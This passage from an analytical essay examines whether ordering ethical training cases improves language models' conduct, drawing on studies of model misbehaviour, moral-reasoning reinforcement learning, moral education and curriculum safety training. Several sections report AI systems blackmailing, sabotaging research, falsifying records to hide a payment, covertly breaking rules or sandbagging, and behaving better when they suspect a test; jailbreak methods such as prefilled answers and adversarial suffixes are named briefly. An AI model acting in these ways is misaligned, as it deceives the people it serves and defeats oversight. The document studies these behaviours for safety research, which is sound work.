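Premise 3 is therefore true of some hard cases and doubtful for others. People can rank cases by difficulty once they have chosen a scale. They can confidently mark answers to many cases where the right choice requires a sacrifice or the ethical problem is easy to miss, but not to many cases where duties conflict. This is a problem for a curriculum that orders cases by how much duties conflict, because the marks would become less reliable as the cases became harder. The least reliable marks would come last, with no later cases to correct them.

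### Better answers in Anthropic's training

If developers can't get a reliable mark for every case, they might do better to give the model fewer but more carefully written answers. The best evidence for this comes from Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

Training on scenarios similar to these tests had cut misconduct only from 22% to 15%, even though a language model had checked that the assistant behaved well in every transcript. Those judgements were presumably correct, but Claude learned little from them. Choosing transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's preference model, which normally judges responses during reinforcement learning, worked even worse. The researchers think that the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising good conduct in such situations.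 Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, so these situations may have been unfamiliar to both models.

The researchers then improved the answers by adding instructions to Claude's prompt while it wrote them, for example to be open about uncertainty and to object to unjust rules without breaking them. They removed these instructions before training. In one of the new answers, the assistant explained that changing performance data would falsify records, admitted that the comparison it faced was unfair, and looked for a proper way to object. The best set of such answers brought the rate down to about 3%. The researchers repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the improvement.

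Another variant resembles practice under pressure. Telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals makes it behave worse, but training it on good answers preceded by this instruction reduced misconduct further.

The most efficient training set consisted of advice to users with dilemmas of their own, such as how to settle a copyright dispute over AI-generated work. The researchers produced these conversations in six steps:

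1. They divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants the model to have, into sections.
2. They generated a difficult situation with fairly high stakes for each prompt.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the user's request.
4. Claude revised the request.
5. Claude answered, with extra instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the whole conversation next to the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

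Three million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct to about 1%, the same result as 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to the test. Leaving out step 4 raised the rate to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%.

Advice without rewritten answers did hardly better than no special training, so the change from tempted assistant to troubled user can't by itself have produced most of the gain in the comparison between 3 million and 85 million tokens. The answers in the test-like scenarios were written with extra instructions but, as Kutasov and colleagues describe them, had no final rewriting. The comparison therefore changes both the kind of case and the quality of the answers. An experiment with rewritten answers to the test-like scenarios would help separate the two.

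Claude Sonnet 4, the model that needed correction, also did the rewriting, and it produced much better teaching material when it had a written standard to work from. This is some evidence that a model can correct an answer against a standard before it reliably acts on that standard. But the method can only be as good as the standard, and a constitution that requires respect for both promises and safety doesn't settle what to tell the crane operator's manager.

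Other experiments in the study suggest that explaining good character helps. In one, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of which concerned blackmail. With a large enough set, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The researchers suspect that a model without relevant safety training treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as AIs do in fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

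The developer studied its own models, using its own tests and standard of good conduct. The researchers did not vary the order of the cases, and they warn that other laboratories may get different results.

### Rewarding moral reasoning

Reinforcement learning makes the marking problem harder to avoid, because every attempt needs a reward. An and Du (*MoralReason*, 2026), De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, and Singh (*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, 2026) each solved this differently in their studies of moral training. None used human markers during training or compared different orders of the cases.

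| Study | Main model | Training material | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and Du | Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 119 dilemmas on which ethical theories disagree | A fixed rule that applies labels written by Claude Sonnet 4 |
| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | Gemma 4, a version with about 4 billion active weights | 156 dilemmas from novels, each argued from five ethical theories | The model itself, which compares its own arguments in pairs |
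| Singh | Gemma 2, 27 billion weights | A repeated game in which two players can cooperate or cheat | Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scores the model's moral reasoning from 0 to 4 |

#### Marking by the book

An and Du ask which act a given theory would recommend, rather than which act is right. In one of their cases, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will again. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned that a utilitarian, who aims for the best overall outcome, would kill him. It concluded that a deontologist, who puts duties and prohibitions first, would refuse, and so would someone guided by virtue. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each theory. They kept only dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, so each case distinguishes between them.

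A choice that matched the theory earned 3 points, the other choice lost 1, and an unclear answer lost 3. The model could also earn up to 2 points for using words typical of the theory, at 0.3 points a word. An and Du chose these values so that the right words could never make up for the wrong choice. This works when some attempts at a dilemma choose correctly and others don't, but it can fail when they all choose wrongly, because GRPO, the training method, only compares attempts with each other. Suppose four attempts all make the wrong choice and contain 0, 1, 2 and 3 of the rewarded words. Their rewards are −1, −0.7, −0.4 and −0.1, which GRPO converts to scores of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training would then reinforce the two wrong answers with the most rewarded words.

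On 50 dilemmas left out of training, the utilitarian copy's alignment score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological copy's from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue copy never improved on its starting score of 0.586. These scores are not percentages of correct choices. If s_f is the rate at which the model's choices match theory f, the score is

exp(s_f/τ) / Σ exp(s_g/τ),

where the sum covers all three theories g, and a small value of τ magnifies the differences between them. With τ = 0.1, for example, a model that matched utilitarianism 80% of the time and each of the others 40% of the time would score about 0.965. An and Du also reported the best score that each copy reached at any point in training, and the deontological copy got worse after its peak. Choosing the peak on the same 50 dilemmas makes the results look somewhat better than they would on fresh ones.

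The study still shows that a small model can learn to apply a theory's verdicts to new dilemmas from the same collection. This result is useful, but it is limited to familiar kinds of cases and doesn't show that the model would act on the theory outside a two-option question.

#### Decisive but pliable

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind started from the idea that a model that argues well will also judge well. Their model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma, then compared every pair twice, once in each order, for 56 comparisons. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

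They tested this judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people. When human readers strongly preferred one argument, the judge agreed with them 93% of the time, excluding pairs it couldn't decide, but when their preference was slight, it agreed only 55% of the time, little better than chance. The judge was therefore least useful for the close comparisons that a hard case is likely to produce.

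After training, the model gave firmer answers. On MoralChoice scenarios that had divided human annotators, swapping the two options changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. In replies to people seeking advice, the share of indirect answers fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. Words such as "must" and "should" became much more common, while "because" and "even if" became rarer.

Its judgement did not improve in the same way. When given accounts of the same conflict from opposite sides, it still agreed with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%). It accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often (7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%). Its accuracy at finding the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

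The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will take its premises from the user's message, because that is the easiest source. If an employer told such an assistant that the supplier didn't mind being underpaid, it might give confident advice without asking whether that was true. Their result also limits what developers can learn from consistency, since a judge can be consistent and still wrong. Inconsistency is certainly a fault, and Kahneman and Klein describe research in which it made clinicians less accurate than simple statistical models of their own decisions.

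The particular judge may explain part of this. The researchers never trained the model against a fixed, stronger judge, and they ran each version of the training only once. But the same pattern appeared in all three versions, including one that used artificial dilemmas instead of dilemmas from novels.

#### Moral training under pressure

Singh asked whether moral training still works when a model is told to play an unethical character or ignore ethics. The largest model practised the cooperation game with such instructions added to a quarter of the training rounds. Singh then tested it on 205 short stories with four possible acts each, and each act had a score from 0 to 1 for harm, deception and similar faults. The hostile instructions raised the untrained model's average score by 0.175. After training in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its reasoning, they raised it by only 0.030.

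A control makes this result more convincing. Another copy was trained with the same hostile instructions but random rewards, and its score rose by 0.168, almost as much as the untrained model's. Exposure to pressure therefore wasn't enough, and something in the judge's marks made the difference, though it isn't clear what. Nobody had compared the marks with human moral judgements, so the model may have learned Claude's opinions, or a style of reasoning that Claude marks highly.

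A third copy received its moral reward for actions in the game instead of for reasoning, and its score rose by 0.045. The gain is puzzling because the model already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training, and only 10 of 3,040 attempts earned a positive moral reward. By the reasoning behind p(1 − p), the model should learn very little from such an easy task. Singh suggests that rare rewards may still push the weights in a useful direction, but admits that the random control was a poor match for a reward this rare. Researchers would need to repeat the result with a better control before using it as evidence against training at the edge of ability.

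The gain in resistance was uneven, as the trained models still behaved considerably worse when told to play one well-known fictional character. Their accuracy also fell from 78% to about 67% on 200 questions from ETHICS, a standard test of everyday moral judgement and duty. The drop came from changed verdicts rather than garbled answers. Developers who compared the ordered and shuffled copies only on resistance to pressure could therefore choose the one with worse judgement.

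## Tests of ordering ethical cases, with people and with models

Psychologists tried something close to an ethical curriculum on schoolchildren decades before anyone trained a language model. They used the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops through six stages in a fixed order. Kohlberg asked people about dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, and scored their reasons rather than their choices. At stage 1, a child worries about punishment. At stage 2 she thinks about what she gets in return, at stage 3 about being good in other people's eyes, and at stage 4 about law and social order. In the last two stages, people appeal to rights and general principles.

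If nobody can skip a stage of moral reasoning, a teacher should do best with arguments one stage above the learner's own. This applies to ethics Ericsson's idea of practising tasks "just beyond present ability".

### Arguments one or two stages up

Elliot Turiel tested the idea in 1966 on boys of about 12 and 13. He first established each boy's stage in an interview. An adult then went through more dilemmas with the boy and gave reasons on both sides, so the boy couldn't just copy a verdict. The reasons all came from a single stage, which was one below the boy's own for some boys and one or two above for others. On a later test, the boys who had heard reasons from one stage above had moved further towards what they heard than those who had heard reasons from two stages above, though the differences were small.

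Lawrence Walker ran a similar experiment in 1982 with children in grades 5 to 7 and got a different result: reasons from two stages above a child's own worked about as well as reasons from one stage above. But the children who heard the two-stage reasons advanced only one stage, so they still followed Kohlberg's order even though the teaching had skipped a step. The image classifiers in *When Do Curricula Work?* also learned easy pictures first, even when the training data was shuffled. If learners take from a hard argument whatever they are ready for, a teacher has less reason to sort arguments by difficulty.

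Moshe Blatt and Kohlberg (1975) tested the idea in classrooms, where pupils at different stages argued about dilemmas for a term. The teacher first supported the arguments one stage above the lowest in the class. Once the pupils seemed to understand these arguments, the teacher challenged them and supported those from the next stage. In Kohlberg's summary, between a quarter and a half of the pupils moved up a stage, the comparison classes hardly changed, and the gains were still there a year later.

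This was a designed order in Ericsson's sense, with a teacher who judged when the class was ready for something harder. But the comparison classes had no such discussions, so the experiment has the same weakness as the studies of simulation training for doctors: it compares a whole program with ordinary schooling. A class that heard the same arguments in random order might have gained just as much.

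André Schlaefli, James Rest and Stephen Thoma pooled 55 studies of moral education in 1985. Programmes built on dilemma discussion raised scores by about 0.41 standard deviations, while academic courses raised them by about 0.09. Programmes shorter than three weeks had little effect, and those longer than 12 weeks did no better than those lasting 3 to 12 weeks.

All of these results concern reasoning. The pooled studies used the Defining Issues Test, in which people read a dilemma and rank the considerations that matter most. Pupils who have discussed dilemmas for a term have practised something very close to the test. Neither this test nor Kohlberg's interview measures conduct, such as whether a pupil would own up to breaking a window.

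### When order changes the principle

The order of moral cases can also change people's minds without teaching them anything. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of scenarios in different orders. In one scenario, a person can save five people from a runaway vehicle by diverting it towards one other person. In another, the only way to save the five is to push someone into its path. Many people accept the first act and reject the second. One justification is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect.

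People who judged the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two cases alike. The philosophers showed order effects about as large as everyone else's. The order also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which many of them must have known for years. A 2015 follow-up found that the effects were no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue, or when participants had to pause and think about other versions of the case.

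These effects appeared within one sitting, so they may not last, and people who want to seem consistent may match their second answer to their first. A language model in training has no such motive, but each update starts from the weights that earlier cases produced. The two copies could therefore end up with different principles for cases where duties conflict, with neither copy better than the other. If the answer key happened to favour one of those principles, a test that measured only agreement with the key would count the difference as an improvement.

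### Ranked answers

Research on models has mostly ordered preference pairs rather than dilemmas. *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences* (Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues, 2024) introduced Curri-DPO, which uses prompts with four answers each, rated by people or GPT-4. It pairs the best answer with each of the other three. Training starts with the best and worst answers, where the difference is easiest to see, and ends with the best and second best.

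For the bookkeeping assistant, the best answer might point out the underpayment and propose a correction. The first round would pair this answer with one that hides the underpayment, and the last round would pair it with one that mentions the underpayment so vaguely that the employer could overlook it. This seems a sensible way to teach fine distinctions, and it doesn't require ranking the cases themselves.

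After each round, the trained model also becomes the new reference model, the fixed copy that DPO uses to measure how far training has moved the model. Pattnaik and colleagues report gains of up to 7.5% over standard DPO on tests of general helpfulness. But in that comparison, standard DPO used one pair per prompt and Curri-DPO used three. The paper also reports that the ordering and the reference updates each helped.

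### A curriculum for refusing harmful requests

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, come closer to the comparison between the two copies. They trained three models of 8 or 9 billion weights (Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi 1.5) to refuse harmful requests, starting from versions that other developers had stripped of their built-in safety training. Each training example paired a safe answer with an unsafe answer to the same request.

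The researchers first had to repair the data, because the labels in two standard datasets often measured the wrong thing. In one dataset, annotators had marked the safer of two answers, but 82% of the preferred answers were still unsafe. In the other, they had marked the more helpful answer, and 87% of the rejected answers were safe, including a refusal to give out a senator's home address. Filtering with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, left only 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. If standard labels are this unreliable for such clear cases, developers should check the labels on dilemmas very carefully.

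#### Scoring difficulty

To score a pair, Kumar and colleagues let the untrained model answer the request. A second, small network turned this answer, the safe answer and the unsafe answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The score is

m = similarity(model's answer, safe answer) − similarity(model's answer, unsafe answer).

If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.5, m is 0.3 and the pair is easy, because the model already answers much like the safe example. If they are 0.4 and 0.7, m is −0.3 and the pair is hard.

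In this study, difficulty is the distance between what the model does now and what it should do. That suits Ericsson's idea of fitting the task to the learner, but it differs from ranking cases by how much duties conflict, how much the right act requires someone to give up, or how hard the moral issue is to notice. A request for malware is easy on all three of these scales, and nearly every case in the study would be about as easy as the fake invoice.

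The score also has practical weaknesses. It relies on one answer per request, measures general similarity of meaning, and stays fixed during training even though the model changes.

#### Letting harder pairs in

The full method, called Staged-Competence, sorts the pairs by score and divides them into three equal groups, from easy to hard. It trains on each group in turn and updates the reference model between groups, as Curri-DPO does. Within each group, it adds a growing pool. The model starts with the easiest 1% of the group, and the share it can draw from at step t of T is

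c(t) = √((1 − 0.01²)t/T + 0.01²).

This is about 50% after a quarter of the steps, 71% after half and 100% at the end, so harder pairs enter more and more slowly.

Kumar and colleagues compared this with standard DPO and three simpler curricula. All five methods used the same pairs and almost always the same number of training steps. They trained every version three times with different random seeds, then tested the models on three sets of harmful requests from other sources and on attacks designed to get around refusals. The table averages their results over the three models. The attack column covers the two attacks with results for all five methods. One forces the model to begin with the opening words of a harmful answer, and the other adds a string of characters that an automated search found to weaken refusals.

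| Method | What changes | Harmful answers | Reduction, in points | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random order | 23.5% | | 34.6% |
| Sequential | Easy-to-hard order | 19.3% | 4.2 | 29.9% |
| Curri-DPO | Three groups, shuffled within each; reference updates | 19.1% | 4.5 | 27.2% |
| Sqrt-Competence | One growing pool | 13.9% | 9.6 | 23.9% |
| Staged-Competence | Three growing pools; reference updates | 9.9% | 13.6 | 15.7% |

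The full method had the lowest rate in every combination of model and test. On cases like those in training, all five methods scored within about three points of one another at telling the safe answer from the unsafe one, so a developer who tested only on such cases would have missed most of the difference.

#### Order, exposure and the reference model

Only the second row tests order alone, and it supports the curriculum. The average rate fell by 5.7 points for Llama, 3.7 for Qwen and 3.2 for Yi. The result for Qwen is weak evidence because its rates under standard DPO had a standard deviation of 5 to 10 points across seeds. The falls for Llama and Yi were large compared with the variation between seeds. This is some of the best evidence that easy-to-hard order can improve a model's conduct on unfamiliar requests, and it contrasts with the null result for reasoning problems in *Rethinking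 Easy-to-Hard*.

However, the 4.2 points could come from something other than starting with easy pairs. The study doesn't include a hard-to-easy version, or one that repeats a single random order on every pass, as the sequential curriculum repeats its sorted order. Sorting also fills each training batch with pairs of similar difficulty.

The growing pool does much more, but it also changes how often the model sees each pair. A pair at difficulty d, measured from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, enters the pool when t/T = d². From then on, it shares the draws with every other pair in the pool. If the average pair gets E exposures, the number of draws that this pair can expect is about

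E ∫ du/√u from d² to 1 = 2E(1 − d),

assuming that the sampler draws evenly from the pool. With the five passes that Kumar and colleagues used, the model sees the easiest pairs about ten times, the middle ones five times and the hardest almost never. In the version with a single pool, the easiest third gets 56% of all exposures and the hardest third 11%.

Much of the gain could therefore come from choosing pairs rather than ordering them, as it did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. To check this, researchers could record every draw from the growing pool, in order, and train another model on the shuffled list.

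Neglect of the hardest pairs can't fully explain why the complete method succeeds, though. Its three groups get equal shares of the training, so the hardest third appears as often as in random order, and only the hardest pairs within each group are rare. The method also updates the reference model by replacing it with the current model. In DPO, the push from a pair weakens as the model moves in the right direction from its reference, so each update restores the push to its starting strength and affects how far the model can move. With Staged-Competence, the gap in probability between safe and unsafe answers grew to about 2.5 times its size under standard DPO, jumping after each reference update.

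Reference updates would have this effect with randomly chosen groups too, but none of the five methods tests that. Curri-DPO, which combines the updates with a coarse easy-to-hard order, did barely better on the harmful requests than the sequential order alone, so the updates may contribute little without the growing pools.

The results behind the averages also differed between models. The single growing pool lowered Qwen's rate by 19 points but Llama's by only 4, and plain sorting lowered Llama's rate by more than that. Most of the pool's apparent advantage over plain sorting therefore comes from Qwen.

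#### How unfamiliar the tests were

Kumar and colleagues sorted the requests by type of harm to see how well the training generalized. Types that each made up less than 5% of the training requests together made up 39% of the test requests. Staged-Competence lowered the rate of harmful answers from 29.7% to 7.5% on these rare types, and from 16.5% to 4.4% on the common ones. For malware and cyberattacks, which made up 2.1% of training, the rate fell from 24.2% to 3.8%.

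The rate of harmful answers fell by more percentage points for the rare types of harm, mostly because it started higher. The method removed about three-quarters of the harmful answers in both groups, and it is encouraging that the improvement carried over fully to the rare types.

It carried over least to requests that the judging model had labelled as "other" or not clearly harmful, where the rate fell only from 51.8% to 32.1%. These are probably the requests that most need judgement. On most of the others, a model can do well by refusing anything that looks dangerous, so the test could cover unfamiliar subjects while still requiring a familiar kind of decision. This would teach the bookkeeping assistant little about how to handle an employer's ordinary request to close a deal.

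The models still answered almost all of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and their scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by 1 to 3 points.

In smaller experiments, with one run per condition, the advantage over standard DPO grew with the size of the Qwen model, from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion weights to 29 at 8 billion. In Elgaar and Amiri's pretraining experiments, by contrast, the benefits shrank as the models grew. On another dataset, four times as large, the full method cut Qwen's rate from 58.5% to 23.2% but Llama's only from 72.2% to 65.6%, a rate that would be unacceptable in a product.

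When the researchers started from the original models with their safety training intact, there was little left to improve, and the largest change was from 6.7% to 3.8%. The main results therefore show how order and exposure can help a model that has to learn refusal from the beginning, whereas developers would usually add ethical cases to a model that has already learned it.

### When safety data enters pretraining

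Order could have a larger effect during pretraining, when the model is forming its basic concepts. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. All the models began with text filtered to remove harmful material. The researchers added modified harmful material at the start, after 20% or 60% of the training, or never. They used modifications such as rewriting a passage to explain why an act is dangerous, or following a harmful request with a refusal.

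With ordinary text generation, the models that got the material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest, both right after pretraining and after instruction training. The models that never got it were the least safe right after pretraining. After further training on harmless mathematics problems, which is known to weaken refusals, starting at 20% gave the best result. This can be compared to a child learning about the world before learning about its dangers, and Sam and colleagues make a similar comparison.

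The best starting point changed when the researchers generated text differently. In some versions, they had also marked harmful passages with a warning tag, which let a search procedure drop any continuation after which the model predicted a tag. With this procedure, the models trained with tags from the beginning gave the fewest harmful answers, perhaps because they had the most training in predicting the tag. Against an automated search for attacks, however, the procedure worked best with a start at 20% or 60%. No single order was best even within one study, so a result about ethical cases might also depend on how developers use the model afterwards.

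Starting earlier also meant more safety training. A model that starts at 20% of the way through pretraining spends 480 billion tokens on the mixture with the added material, and one that starts at 60% spends 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that more of the material did not consistently make the models safer. That rules out the explanation that more is always better, but an intermediate amount could still be best. Spreading the same amount evenly over all of pretraining would have separated the effect of timing from that of quantity.

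### Helpfulness before or after harmlessness

Developers also have to decide the order in which to train whole objectives. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on helpfulness and then harmlessness, and also in the reverse order. They measured the share of test pairs on which training had moved the model towards the better answer, so 50% means no change from the original model.

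On one widely used dataset, training a model on harmlessness raised its harmlessness score to 67.0% but lowered its helpfulness score to 38.1%. Training it on helpfulness afterwards raised helpfulness to 57.8% and lowered harmlessness to 61.4%. With the opposite order, the model ended at 55.4% for helpfulness and 59.7% for harmlessness, so starting with harmlessness was slightly better for both. In both orders, the second stage undid part of the gain from the first.

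On a second dataset, harmlessness was much easier to learn, reaching 95.6% and measuring 95.9% after later training on helpfulness. A strong early lesson can evidently survive a different later one, at least when the two don't conflict much. Bhandari and colleagues also found that training on the second objective pushed the weights in a direction nearly independent of the first, rather than directly against it. The partial forgetting in the first dataset must then have a less direct cause, such as gradual drift in weights that both objectives use.

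Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, tried to prevent such interference by restricting the second stage to changes that should barely affect the first, but the order still affected the results. When helpfulness came last, the model won 71% of comparisons for helpfulness and gave harmless answers to 88% of dangerous requests. When harmlessness came last, the figures were 62% and 93%. The averages of the two scores were similar, at about 80 and 77, so Lin and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to training order. But a developer who cared mainly about helpfulness would notice the 9-point difference in that score.

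These experiments vary what the model learns first, not how difficult the first examples are. They still matter for ethical curricula because a curriculum that accidentally sorts cases by subject also trains the model on one objective after another.

### A direct experiment

Kumar and colleagues compared orders, but on harmful requests. A direct test would use ethical cases and change only their order.

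Suppose the developers again have a thousand cases in four levels of 250, and time for 4,000 exposures. Every copy should see every case exactly four times. The developers could then compare four orders:

| Order | How the 4,000 exposures run |
|---|---|
| Clear to hard | All 1,000 exposures to the clearest level, then the next level, and so on |
| Hard to clear | The same sequence of levels in reverse |
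| Random | A new shuffle of all 4,000 exposures for each run |
| Rising mixture | Four phases of 1,000, each with 700 exposures from its own level and 100 from each other level |

The rising mixture generally moves from clear cases to hard ones, but never leaves out any level for long. Every level should contain the same kinds of duty in the same proportions.

How much one gives up by doing the right thing is a good scale of difficulty for this test, because people can usually agree on the answers. Using it also tests two opposing predictions. The analogy with deliberate practice favours starting with cases where honesty is easy. Brown and Young's model of goal learning suggests the opposite, because early cases in which honesty is also profitable strengthen both honesty and the attraction to profit. If the copies trained on hard cases before clear ones did best, order would matter, but the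 prediction from deliberate practice would be wrong. If both sorted orders beat the shuffled one equally, the benefit would come from sorting and not from starting with clear cases.

Some training details could spoil the comparison. Developers often shrink the training steps over time, which would give the last cases less influence than the first, so the steps should stay the same size. If the method is DPO, the reference model should stay fixed or change at the same points in every copy.

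The number of runs matters as much as the design. If the standard deviation between seeds is s and each order gets n runs, the standard error of the difference between two orders is s√(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the difference usually needs to be about 2.8 times this error. Detecting the 4.2-point difference that order alone made in the study by Kumar and colleagues would take about 4 runs per order if s is 2 points, and about 22 if s is 5. In that study, s was roughly 2 for Llama and more than 5 for Qwen.

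Even 22 runs for each of four orders would be feasible at this scale. Kumar and colleagues needed 450 to 600 hours on a single graphics processor for their 45 main runs, including the tests. At that rate, 88 runs would take roughly 900 to 1,200 hours, not much more than their whole project used.

The test cases should include kinds of situation that are missing from training. If the training cases concern invoices, contracts and promises, the tests could give the model control of an email account containing a secret it could exploit, or have it review a friendly user's flawed work. The tests should also include harmless situations that resemble the training cases, to catch a copy that flags wrongdoing where there is none. On cases where duties conflict, the developers should record which duty each copy favours, since the order of the training cases might change that without changing the score.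 They should then train all the copies on something unrelated, such as mathematics, and run the same tests again.

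## Whether better performance amounts to a disposition

Even if the clear-to-hard copies did best in every comparison in that experiment, they might have gained only a competence, as a student can get better at exams, and not the disposition that premise 5 requires. Philosophers have argued about the human version of this problem since antiquity, because it bears on whether virtue can be a skill.

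### The willing mistake

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from craft by saying that someone who errs willingly is preferable in a craft but worse in practical wisdom and the virtues. If a piano teacher plays a wrong note on purpose so that a pupil can hear how it sounds, nobody thinks less of her playing, though the same note played by accident would count against it. But when we judge honesty, a bookkeeper who misstates a debt on purpose is worse than one who miscounts.

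The difference between being able to act well and being disposed to do so is a problem for the skill model of virtue. A locksmith who stops working, or who takes up burglary, is still skilled with locks. A person who tells the truth only when it suits him isn't honest, even if he could tell it well whenever he chose. Dougherty (2020), in *The Importance of Roles in the Skill Analogy*, lists seven common objections to the skill model. Two are close to this point: that deliberate mistakes count against virtue but not against skill, and that virtue is a disposition to act well while skill is only a capacity to do so. If these objections are right, practising honesty could give someone the ability to be honest without making him honest.

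### Annas, Stichter and a critic

Julia Annas argues in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011) that virtue resembles only some skills, such as building, tennis and playing the piano, which require what she calls the drive to aspire. A learner with this drive wants to understand why things are done a certain way, to act on her own understanding instead of copying, and to keep improving. Tying shoelaces is not such a skill, because nobody expects people to keep getting better at it. Annas thinks someone who no longer wants to improve doesn't fully have a skill of this kind, so the motivation is part of the skill.

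Dougherty objects that someone can lose all interest in getting better and still be the best builder in the world. People may need a drive to improve in order to acquire a skill, but it doesn't follow that the drive is part of having the skill.

The first of Stichter's own two replies relies on research on expertise. Becoming an expert and remaining one takes years of deliberate practice, and learners have to monitor their own mistakes when no coach is there. In *The Skillfulness of Virtue* (2018), Stichter combines this research with theories of self-regulation, which concern how people set goals and keep to them. *Comments on Stichter’s The Skillfulness of Virtue* praises him for treating psychologists' findings about moral failure as a list of problems to work on. For example, people often fail to help in an emergency when others are standing by. Someone who knows this can decide in advance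 that if a stranger collapses, she will help even if nobody else does.

Stichter's second reply is that we can judge the performer as well as the performance. Playing a match half-heartedly doesn't show that a tennis player lacks skill, but it counts against her as a tennis player, because a good player is committed to the game. Half-hearted kindness counts against a person in much the same way.

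Dougherty answers that this reply doesn't make commitment part of skill, because we can judge someone's commitment and find that she has none. The reply also doesn't apply to everyone with a skill. A retired doctor may still know how to treat patients, but nobody blames her for not treating them. Dougherty would therefore compare the virtuous person with someone who fills a role well, such as a good doctor, rather than someone who merely has a skill. If Serena Williams had won Wimbledon and then said she played only for the prize money, we would think less of her as a tennis player without thinking she played any worse.

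I think Dougherty is right about where the commitment comes from. Stichter also concedes that expertise doesn't require anyone to ask whether a skill's aim is worth pursuing, because the aim is fixed, as winning is in tennis. A person could practise deceptive advertising with clear goals, good feedback and complete dedication, but lack the practical wisdom to see that he should stop. Stichter still counts virtues as skills, but holds that practical wisdom has to guide them.

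The *Comments* raise a separate problem with practice. A courageous soldier doesn't want to be in combat, so someone who sought out combat to practise might acquire a taste for it instead of courage. Similarly, a model trained on a thousand cases with hidden wrongdoing might learn to look for wrongdoing everywhere.

Stichter's first reply is much weaker for models than for people. A violinist who has practised for ten years has shown that she cares about the violin, but a model's training doesn't depend on its motivation, so its excellence is no evidence of commitment. But training makes some acts more likely and others less likely, rather than just giving a model an ability it can use or ignore, so developers can train a tendency directly. They can't assume that the tendency will extend beyond the training cases, especially since people's practised skills often fail to carry over to different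 tasks.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A single good attempt can show that a model is able to act well, but the model has to act well on nearly every attempt to show a disposition to do so.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of Marcus, the fictional founder of a company that is closing down. The files show a payment of $35,000 to his personal account, and he wants to send investors a final figure that conceals it. In one run, GPT-5.5 noticed that the figure would understate what the investors were due and refused to send it. In another, it sent the figure, wrote a reassuring reply to an investor who had questioned it, and removed the payment from the company's records. It tampered with records in 13 of 20 runs.

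If 65% is the true rate and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five runs is free of tampering is

1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.88,

while the chance that all five are is

0.35⁵ ≈ 0.005.

An employer who relied on the model five times would almost certainly end up with at least one false record, even though a developer who looked at the best of five runs would probably conclude that the model can keep honest records.

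Testing for rare failures takes many more runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash didn't tamper with any records in 20 runs each, but by the method Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars, each model's true rate could still be as high as 16%. Bringing that limit below 1% would take about 380 runs per model without a failure.

### When the model doesn't suspect a test

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published in September 2025, describes the best-known attempt to train models to behave well even when nobody is watching. The researchers wanted to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They gave two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, written principles against deception and trained them to reason about these principles before acting.

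After training, on 26 evaluations that differed from the training cases, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This large improvement on unfamiliar cases is what premise 5 predicts.

However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, awareness of being tested made covert actions less common and unawareness made them more common. The researchers concluded that awareness might explain part of the improvement.

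A simple model shows how. Let a be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, r₁ its rate of covert actions in those runs, and r₀ its rate in the others. The overall rate is

a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀.

Suppose r₁ is 2% and r₀ is 20%. If training raises a from 30% to 90% and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls from 14.6% to 3.8%, although the model behaves as before when it suspects nothing.

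Even if o3 never acted covertly when it suspected a test, the same formula implies that awareness alone could explain the fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% only if the trained model suspected a test in at least 97% of runs. That seems unlikely, but it is hard to rule out because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. I suspect the training changed both the model's tendency to act covertly and its awareness of being tested.

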